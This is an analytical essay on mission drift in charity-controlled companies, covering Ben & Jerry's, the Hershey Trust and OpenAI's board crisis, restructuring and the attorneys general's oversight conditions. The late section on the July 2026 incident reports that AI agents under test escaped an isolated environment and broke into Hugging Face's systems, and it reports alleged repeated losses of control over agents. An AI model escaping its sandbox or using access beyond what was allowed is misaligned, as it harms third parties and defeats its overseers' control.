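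The new rules could have applied only to future appointments, but they removed sitting directors in the middle of a lawsuit against the owner. That timing makes a routine governance change a less convincing explanation. Magnum still has a case for the rules, since many companies limit directors' terms and Mittal had served for twice the new maximum. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Magnum also accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct. Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

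The owner's power over money has had a more direct effect. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's grantmaking charity, lost its funding in April 2025 and had to leave its offices by 15 July 2026. It plans to suspend operations at the end of December unless a court rules in its favour. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that this puts $600,000 a year in grants to Vermont organisations at risk. An audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls and governance, but the foundation disputes the findings and told Reuters that earlier audits had raised no such concerns. Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

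A shortage of money cannot explain this. Ben & Jerry's has annual revenue of more than $1 billion, over four times its sales in 1999, and its sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026. The Vermont grants amount to less than a tenth of 1% of that revenue. If the audit's findings were the real obstacle, Magnum would probably resume similar grants once a body with better controls could make them. In August 2026 the company signalled that it meant to replace the foundation entirely, so a fair test will be whether the new body's grants go to the same kinds of groups and whether anyone independent of Magnum chooses them.

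The directors' lawsuit has mostly failed so far. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of its ten claims and part of an eighth. He read the merger agreement as giving neither the foundation nor the class of directors who sued a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors may still sue for themselves over payments they say Unilever missed.

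Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Nora Benavidez is a civil rights lawyer, Michael McAfee runs a research institute on economic and racial equity, and Eva Schulte leads an environmental charity. They are not obvious choices for an owner that wants a silent board, but two insiders sit with them. Jochanan Senf, the chief executive, joined Unilever in 2003, and Michiel Kruyt spent 15 years there and was once global brand director of Magnum ice cream. Ben Cohen, who founded the company with Jerry Greenfield, told Wells-Spackman (2026), for *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the new directors' appointments were improper. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance its merger agreement requires.

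It is hard to tell from the new board members' careers how free they are to disagree with Magnum. Their predecessors' independence became clear only when they voted to sue the owner. The new board would face a similar test if it wanted to make a statement that Magnum thought would drive away customers.

Ben & Jerry's still campaigns, so its social mission has not simply ended. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026) mentions the company's support for refugees in Britain and Senf's public comments on democracy and the American midterm elections. The dispute is about who decides which causes are too costly to take up. *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the founders want to take the brand out of Magnum. Senf has breakfast with Cohen every six to eight weeks, but stresses that Cohen has no formal role.

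### Power without a shortage of money

These four cases cannot show how often missions survive such conflicts. Each was chosen because it illustrates a different holder of power. All four became well known because of a fight over control, while charities on good terms with the companies they own seldom make the news. Even if all four missions had collapsed, the rate of collapse among hybrid nonprofits could still be 1% or 50%.

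The table compares the cases on the four signs of drift.

| Case | Stated purpose | Spending | People served | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey Trust | Still the school | Directors' pay limited; endowment still concentrated in one company | Still the pupils, but the blocked sale mainly protected local workers | State gained notice of new directors; trust promised to seek a court's approval for a sale |
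| .org registry | Stayed a nonprofit | No new debt, and no endowment for the Internet Society | .org users kept a nonprofit supplier | Stayed with the Internet Society |
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation's purpose not in dispute | Grants not in dispute | Not in dispute | Foundation took a closer hold on the company |
| Ben & Jerry's | Social mission kept on paper | Owner cut off the brand's foundation | Vermont charities may lose grants | Shifted towards the owner |

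None of the four organisations was running out of cash when the conflict began. The Hershey Trust wanted safer investments and the Internet Society wanted an endowment. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what a board does when it cannot pay its bills. They do show that a board can lose its members or its freedom of action without a shortage of money, which weakens any explanation of drift that relies on financial pressure alone.

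The people with power also had their own interests, and the mission did best where these happened to coincide with it. Becerra's objection helped charities that use .org addresses, while Fisher's helped chocolate workers more than schoolchildren. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had good reason to care about the company that pays for its grants, but Magnum owns a brand whose political statements can upset customers. A charity that relies on an outside protector should therefore ask what the protector stands to gain, and whether an election or a change of owner would alter that.

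Legal rights mattered most when they governed who could sit on the board. Novo Nordisk's employee directors stayed because the foundation did not control their seats. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a written mission to protect, but three of them lost their seats under new eligibility rules. Castel has allowed the directors to challenge those rules. If they win, Magnum will have to find another way to change the board's membership or accept directors it would not have chosen.

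## OpenAI's board from the 2023 crisis to the 2025 restructuring

Unlike the directors who defended Ben & Jerry's social mission against a more powerful owner, OpenAI's directors held the legal power in 2023. They ran the charity that controlled the company, and no investor had a vote on the charity's board. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days he was back and most of them had left.

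### A charity above a capped company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that did its own research. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power, and in 2019 it set up a company under the charity to raise money from investors. OpenAI later explained the arrangement in a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*.

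The company capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit beyond these caps would go to the charity. The charity moved some of its assets into the company in exchange for a capped stake, at a price based on an independent valuation. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

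By 2023 Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company and supplied the supercomputers that trained its models, but it had no seat on the charity's board.

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine members and soon lost three. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on Mozilla's board during its 2014 crisis, left because he was investing in other AI companies. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. The other six reportedly could not agree on replacements. Dismissing Altman required five votes at the start of the year but only four by the autumn, when four directors wanted to dismiss him.

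### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director. They also took Greg Brockman, the company's president, off the board he had chaired. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned from the company that day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

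Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, initially without a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

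Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used, so employees who moved there could have resumed much of their work. Microsoft therefore had great influence over the outcome, although it had no vote on the board.

Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. This is right in principle, since a charity can close without drifting from its purpose. But OpenAI's collapse would probably have sent its researchers to an ordinary company with no charitable purpose. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore have had good reason to give way, so the old board's surrender is weak evidence of what its members wanted.

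The employees' motives are also in dispute. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to intervene at OpenAI, and attributed the employees' support for Altman to their financial stakes. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support" for this claim. That reply is too strong, because when the board dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. But having a financial motive does not prove that they acted on it. Many of them also admired Altman, and the board would not tell them what he had done.

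### What the directors had against Altman

More specific complaints came out later. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance that OpenAI would release ChatGPT, or that he owned the company's start-up fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati.

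Murati's testimony supports parts of both sides' accounts. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she testified by video in May 2026 that Altman had deceived senior leaders and caused distrust among them, "creating chaos". But she had also feared the turmoil would make OpenAI fall apart, and had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions. They found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the old directors had acted within their authority but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the dismissal had not resulted from concerns about product safety,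 the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors.

This only partly vindicates Altman, since a board can normally dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, without proving misconduct. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, both owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. Because OpenAI published only the summary, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

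Most of the known complaints concern the chief executive's honesty. The conclusion about safety also counts against the popular account of the crisis, in which directors loyal to the mission fought an executive who wanted profit. But honesty and the mission are connected, because a board cannot judge whether the company is serving its mission if it cannot trust what its chief executive tells it.

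### Seventeen directors in three years

The table lists everyone who sat on the charity's board between January 2023 and the restructuring of October 2025.

| Director | Background | On the board | Business ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI | Until November 2023; again from March 2024 | Investor in many technology companies, some of which deal with OpenAI |
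| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI | Until November 2023 | Large stake in OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | Until November 2023 | Stake in OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Former chief technology officer of Facebook | Throughout | Runs Quora, whose Poe service offers OpenAI's models |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Until November 2023 | None prominent |
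| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Until November 2023 | Formerly ran a mapping company |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn | Until March 2023 | Microsoft director; investor in AI companies |
| Shivon Zilis | Technology executive and investor | Until March 2023 | Executive at Musk's Neuralink |
| Will Hurd | Former congressman and CIA officer | Until mid-2023 | Worked at an investment bank |
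| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | From November 2023 | Co-founded Sierra, an AI company that uses OpenAI's models |
| Larry Summers | Former Treasury secretary and president of Harvard | From November 2023 | Director of the payments company Block when he joined |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | From March 2024 | Director of the drug company Pfizer |
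| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | From March 2024 | Director of Paramount when she joined |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of Instacart | March 2024 to May 2025 | Left the board to run OpenAI's applications business |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | From June 2024 | None prominent when he joined |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor who studies AI safety | From August 2024 | Co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company |
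| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of an infrastructure investment firm | From January 2025 | Senior executive at BlackRock, a partner of Microsoft in funding data centres |

By October 2025 the board had nine members again, and only Altman and D'Angelo had served on it before the crisis. The new board had more experience running large organisations than the old one, but less experience in AI policy. Like the 2023 board, it included people with business ties to OpenAI. The earlier board had included a Microsoft director and a man whose company offered OpenAI's models to its customers.

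How the directors were chosen is better evidence of drift than their careers. Altman's side and the outgoing directors negotiated over the first three seats while nearly the whole workforce was threatening to leave. The outgoing directors won three concessions: D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman stayed off it, and Altman accepted an investigation. D'Angelo kept his seat, but the other two concessions ended in less than four months, when OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024 that the investigation was over and Altman was rejoining the board.

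The new directors were chosen under pressure, but that does not make them disloyal to the charity. OpenAI told the attorney general that they had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board but gave it up in July 2024. The board's legal right to dismiss Altman never changed, but any director considering it would remember what happened to the directors who dismissed him in 2023.

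### Giving up control, then keeping it

The rebuilt board soon had to decide whether to keep the capped-profit company. According to OpenAI, many investors declined to invest because they wanted ordinary shares, and those who invested attached conditions. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but could cut its investment to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

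On 27 December 2024 the board proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run OpenAI's operations. The charity would give up control in exchange for shares, and would hire staff to fund work in health care, education and science. It would have been much like a hospital's conversion foundation, which has a lot of money but no say over the business.

In April 2025, the petitioners objected to this plan and compared it to the conversions of nonprofit health providers in the 1990s. On 5 May, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's board announced that the charity would stay in control. OpenAI answered the petition on 15 May, telling California's attorney general that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring "that is not being contemplated". That was true by then, but giving up control was still the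 board's published plan when the petitioners wrote. OpenAI also argued that the California statute used against the health providers covered only health facilities.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had attached conditions. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the charity's stake of about 26% in the new PBC at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would receive more shares if the company's value reached a set milestone. It committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI, but set no deadline for spending it.

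The charity kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors but lost its power to decide alone when OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, so the charity's board could have used that decision to limit what OpenAI's largest commercial partner received. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts has to verify any such decision, and some of Microsoft's rights continue after AGI arrives.

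### What the charity gave up with the caps

Under the old structure, the charity would have received little until investors and employees reached the caps on their returns, and nearly everything after that. In the restructuring, it gave up part of those later profits, which could have been very large, in exchange for a fixed number of ordinary shares that have value from the start.

Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion. Under the old terms, the charity would get everything the company paid out above $1 trillion, ignoring the charity's own capped stake. Under the new terms, it would get 26% of the total payout, ignoring the extra shares and any dilution when the company sells more stock. The new terms would therefore be better for the charity if the total payout was below about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it was above that. If the company paid out $500 billion,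 the charity would get $130 billion under the new terms and nothing under the old. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the charity would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

Payouts of $10 trillion do not have to be likely to affect which claim is worth more. Suppose they have probability p, and that otherwise the company pays out $500 billion. The old claim has an expected value of 9p trillion dollars, and the new one has an expected value of 2.6p + 0.13(1 − p) trillion. The old claim is worth more whenever p exceeds about 2%. OpenAI set up the caps because it thought AGI might produce wealth on this scale, so under its own founding assumptions, the old claim looks more valuable than the one that replaced it.

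Several things favour the new terms. The foundation can sell shares or borrow against them long before the caps would have been reached, and its first $100 billion could do more good than a much later $100 billion. The extra shares would restore some of the lost value, although Taylor did not say how many there would be. The charity's old claim may also have been weaker than it looked. According to press reports from before the crisis, OpenAI had agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, caps of $1 trillion would reach about $6.2 trillion in ten years, and the charity's share of a $10 trillion payout would fall from $9 trillion to $3.8 trillion. The board that broke up in November 2023, or an earlier one, had therefore begun to weaken the charity's claim before the new directors arrived.

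In February 2025 a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, which gives a rough check on the price. The board rejected the bid. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, 26% of the company would have been worth only about $41 billion. But Musk's group was also bidding for control, which the charity has kept, and OpenAI called the bid a sham by a competitor.

### How the mission's wording changed

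OpenAI has described its purpose in legal documents, a public charter and its annual tax returns. The table lists the main versions. It dates each tax return by the year the return covers, although charities usually file many months later.

| Year | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | Technology that "will benefit the public", open source "when applicable" |
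| 2016 | Tax return | To benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; also to help build "safe" AI and share plans openly |
| 2018 | Charter | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| 2018 | Tax return | No longer includes the promise to share plans openly |
| 2020 | Amended certificate | Adopts the charter's aim and drops open source |
| 2022 and 2023 | Tax returns | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
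| 2024 | Tax return, filed in November 2025 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax return, which covers the rebuilt board's first full year, omits the word "safely." The new directors did not write this shorter version, which dates from 2018 and had been the charity's legal purpose since 2020, but critics took the omission as a sign of drift. In its letter of May 2025, OpenAI described its mission once as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity" and elsewhere without mentioning safety.

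The same edit removed the phrase about financial return. This removal attracted less attention but reflects more exactly what had changed, because an organisation selling ordinary shares to investors can hardly claim it has no need to earn them a return. The older edits suggest a longer trend, since OpenAI dropped its promises of openness between 2018 and 2020, when none of the directors who joined after the crisis was on the board.

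Drift in whom OpenAI serves is harder to measure because its mission covers "all of humanity". OpenAI cites ChatGPT's free version as proof that it spreads AI's benefits, and in May 2025 it counted more than 500 million users. A company that cared only about profit might also give away a basic version to attract paying customers. A better test would be whether OpenAI kept the free version after it began to reduce profits.

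### Musk v. Altman

The commercial turn also led one of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk, to sue. He had given the charity about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed another in federal court on 5 August. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

Musk originally brought 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, and two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury. These were that they had broken a charitable trust, meaning a binding duty to use his gifts for a particular charitable purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of assisting the breach. OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

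The case shows that a donor can do little about mission drift. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims Musk had made on the charity's behalf because he lacked standing. California's attorney general refused him permission to sue in the state's name. In January 2026 Musk asked for more than $100 billion for himself, to come from the charity. In April he asked instead for the money to go to the charity and for Altman to lose his board seat. OpenAI (2026) objected that this revived the dismissed claims and that, under California law, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal.

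On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury of nine took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The time limits were two years for one claim and three for the other (The Ringer, 2026). Because Musk sued in August 2024, he needed grounds for complaint that he could not reasonably have discovered before August 2022 for the first claim and August 2021 for the second. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* (IBTimes UK) reports that Musk testified he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances.

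On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, or whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. When the judge refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, she said the case would depend on the trust question (Fortune, 2025). Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* pointed out at the time that Musk's lack of a written gift agreement was a weakness. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also left open whether Microsoft had knowingly helped in any breach, and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have barred him from suing.

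The trial was an even poorer test of the rebuilt board. Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, said in his deposition that the 2025 restructuring itself did not concern him and that he objected to earlier ones. A verdict for Musk would therefore have been mainly against decisions made before the crisis.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. No ruling on an appeal had appeared by early December 2026. Musk complained that the judge had granted "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet", in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This overstates the problem, since time limits on lawsuits generally allow for wrongs that a plaintiff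 could not have discovered, and OpenAI had announced the 2019 change publicly. California's attorney general also has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, but, having just approved the restructuring, is unlikely to challenge the steps that led to it.

### Whether the mission needed the money

OpenAI defends both the 2019 company and the 2025 restructuring by arguing that a charity cannot influence a technology it cannot afford to build, so raising capital is part of its mission. Its charter says that it must be at the forefront of AI to be effective. OpenAI told the attorney general that GPT-3, which it released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT, released two years earlier. It also cited Google's plan to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion. It argued that if it fell behind, companies without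 a charitable purpose would control AGI.

The figures are persuasive evidence that competing is expensive, but the argument would justify any concession to investors as long as a richer competitor existed. It also assumes that OpenAI would behave better than its rivals with the same technology, which depends on the commitments that investors want it to loosen. Drawing on their own experience, Toner and McCauley argued in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit.

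Critics also point to the people who gained financially. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, OPB reported. OpenAI says it could not hire the researchers it needs without offering them a share in its success. This is probably true of researchers whom competitors are trying to recruit, but it does not show that stakes as large as Brockman's were necessary.

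In April 2025, twelve former employees took a position between the two sides in a court brief supporting Musk. They accepted that OpenAI needed a company to attract talent, and called the charity's control over it a "fundamental safeguard". OpenAI later quoted their words to the attorney general to defend its structure, although its board had still planned to give up that control when they filed the brief.

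The board's change of plan helps separate its own preferences from financial pressure. In December 2024 the directors presented ending the charity's control as one of the changes needed to raise enough money. Just over four months later they decided the charity would keep control, and the investors stayed. SoftBank went ahead with its investment, and the company's valuation rose to $500 billion. The need for capital can therefore explain why the profit caps had to be removed, since investors had asked for ordinary shares, but not why the directors had been willing to end the charity's control.

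The directors may have overestimated what investors would demand. Either way, they kept control only after talks with two attorneys general whose approval they needed.

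## OpenAI's first year under the attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's charity kept control of its company in October 2025 on terms negotiated by two state attorneys general. In California, Rob Bonta's office signed and published a memorandum of understanding with the charity (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, issued a statement of no objection with largely the same conditions. Her office hired its own financial adviser for the review and describes the beneficiaries it represents as "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

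The California agreement has no end date, unlike the conditions on the Caritas Christi hospitals, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But it appoints no monitor and sets no fines. If OpenAI breaks a promise, the attorney general has to go to court in San Francisco. He can hire experts at the charity's expense to review major transactions, which helps with the staff shortages common in such offices.

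### What OpenAI promised

The charity's Class N shares let it choose the company's directors. While the charity holds them, the company needs the charity's written approval to change its stated public benefit, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. The charity's board may give up the shares, and several of the other protections would then lapse.

The company's directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security, without the balancing of interests that a public benefit corporation normally requires. The agreement does not define "safety and security," and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Suppose the directors are deciding whether to spend $200 million on better monitoring of models during testing. They must ignore the cost to stockholders if this counts as a safety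 decision, but they may weigh it if it counts as a budget decision.

Even with a clear definition, a director could reject the monitoring without considering stockholders at all. OpenAI argues that its mission requires it to stay at the forefront of AI, and a director who accepts that argument could do so because the monitoring would slow the company down.

The charity's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the risk is within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive its papers. The company must give the charity the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides.

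The table compares the main conditions with the public record. Much of the record comes from Not For Private Gain's review in September 2026.

| Condition | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Charity appoints the company's directors through Class N shares | Still in place |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Written into the company's charter; critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
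| Safety committee can halt releases | Two formal requests for delay, at unknown dates |
| Company supplies the staff the charity needs | No known staff for overseeing the company as of September |
| Within a year, one director besides the committee's chair sits only on the charity's board | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board judges who qualifies; critics dispute it |
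| Independent directors run the audit, pay and nominating committees | No public confirmation as of September |
| Directors on both boards have yearly training in their duties | No public confirmation as of September |
| Company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report found |
| Charity gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the company's mission | No such change known |

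The annual report is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether it exists. OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December 2026, more than five weeks after the restructuring's first anniversary. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no deadline, so OpenAI could argue that the first is not yet late. The report may also reveal little, because the board decides what goes into it (Ebrahim, 2026).

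He is also concerned that neither the charity's mission nor the company's mentions safety, and told Fortune (2026) that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The agreement partly addresses this concern, because the attorney general can enforce the rule on safety decisions regardless of the mission's wording. It helps others less, because it applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general.

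### What the safety committee has done

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted.

This is the best public evidence that the committee has real power, but it is not publicly known when or why the committee asked for the delays. The charity's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, so either request may have come before the agreements. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that the company could easily accept.

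Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the charity had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders no longer see the charity as the company's overseer. That may read too much into one answer, because the question was about research, which the charity doesn't do. But Taylor's description left out the committee's power over the company, the main thing the attorneys general preserved.

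The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September there was no public sign that anyone worked for them full time. Money cannot be the obstacle, because twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.04% of the company's annualised revenue, which EconoTimes puts at about $50 billion. The charity's board also has the final say over what the company must provide. OpenAI may have assigned people without announcing it, but if the committee has no staff, the most likely reason is that the charity's directors have not insisted on any.

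OpenAI's internal rules have not kept up with the agreements either. Its Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is safe to develop further or release. As of September 2026 the company had not revised it since April 2025, so it didn't mention that the committee belongs to the charity or can halt a release. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework. In May the company had published a narrower set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. These rules mostly cover models used outside the company, and breaking them can bring penalties under California's AI safety law. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

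OpenAI has held back at least one model since the agreements. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It is not publicly known whether the committee ordered the decision, advised it or heard about it afterwards.

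The decision to shelve the model counts against the simplest criticism of OpenAI, that it always puts revenue first. But a board that cared only about profit might have done the same, because California was already investigating the company and another failure could have been very expensive.

### The July incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June but advised that there was no need to stop them.

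OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew of these warnings. If it did, it could have required the company to pause the tests, since its authority covers the development of models as well as their release. If it did not, the mission-only rule may never have applied, because the rule binds directors, not the engineers who decided to continue. Kolter described a committee that reviews models before release, but this failure happened earlier, during testing. A committee without its own staff would depend on the company's managers to tell it about such problems.

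OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. Such oversight is part of the committee's job, but the committee's own role also needs to be investigated.

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November it sued the company and the charity. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

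Just over a year earlier, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) had announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". But Bonta's lawsuit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on the agreement that contains those concessions, so the agreement remains untested in court. The lawsuit may not rely on the agreement because a breach of the mission-only rule is hard to prove. The state would have to show what the directors had considered, whereas for the claims it brought, it can compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with what happened.

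In the agreement, OpenAI promised to make senior people available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and to give the office timely information about the company's operations. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI has answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the meetings have not given the state the information it needs to supervise the charity.

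Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once each, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The charity would pay its share from charitable assets, which the attorney general is supposed to protect, so an order to change OpenAI's testing would serve the mission better than a large fine.

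OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

On the day of the lawsuit, the company also announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessments could give outsiders much better evidence than they have now. They would also strengthen the charity's control if the assessors reported directly to the safety committee. Otherwise, they would mainly add to what the company's managers know.

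### Nine directors on two boards

The charity has added three directors since the restructuring and lost one, Larry Summers, who resigned in November 2025. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the charity and the company in July 2026. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the charity's board on 9 September. He and Kolter are the only members of that 11-person board who do not also sit on the company's.

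The timing of the bankers' appointments suggests that OpenAI's finances influenced the choice. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported in June that the company had filed confidentially to list its shares. Two people who run large financial companies joined the following month. Resource dependence theory predicts such appointments. Both men's companies are also OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website. None of this shows that either man would neglect the mission, and it is not publicly known who proposed them.

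Christiano's appointment is evidence to the contrary. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the agreements, suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, because it came soon after the Hugging Face incident and just before the deadline. That may be true, but what he can do in the job matters more. He can question the company's safety decisions knowledgeably, and he has no duty to its stockholders.

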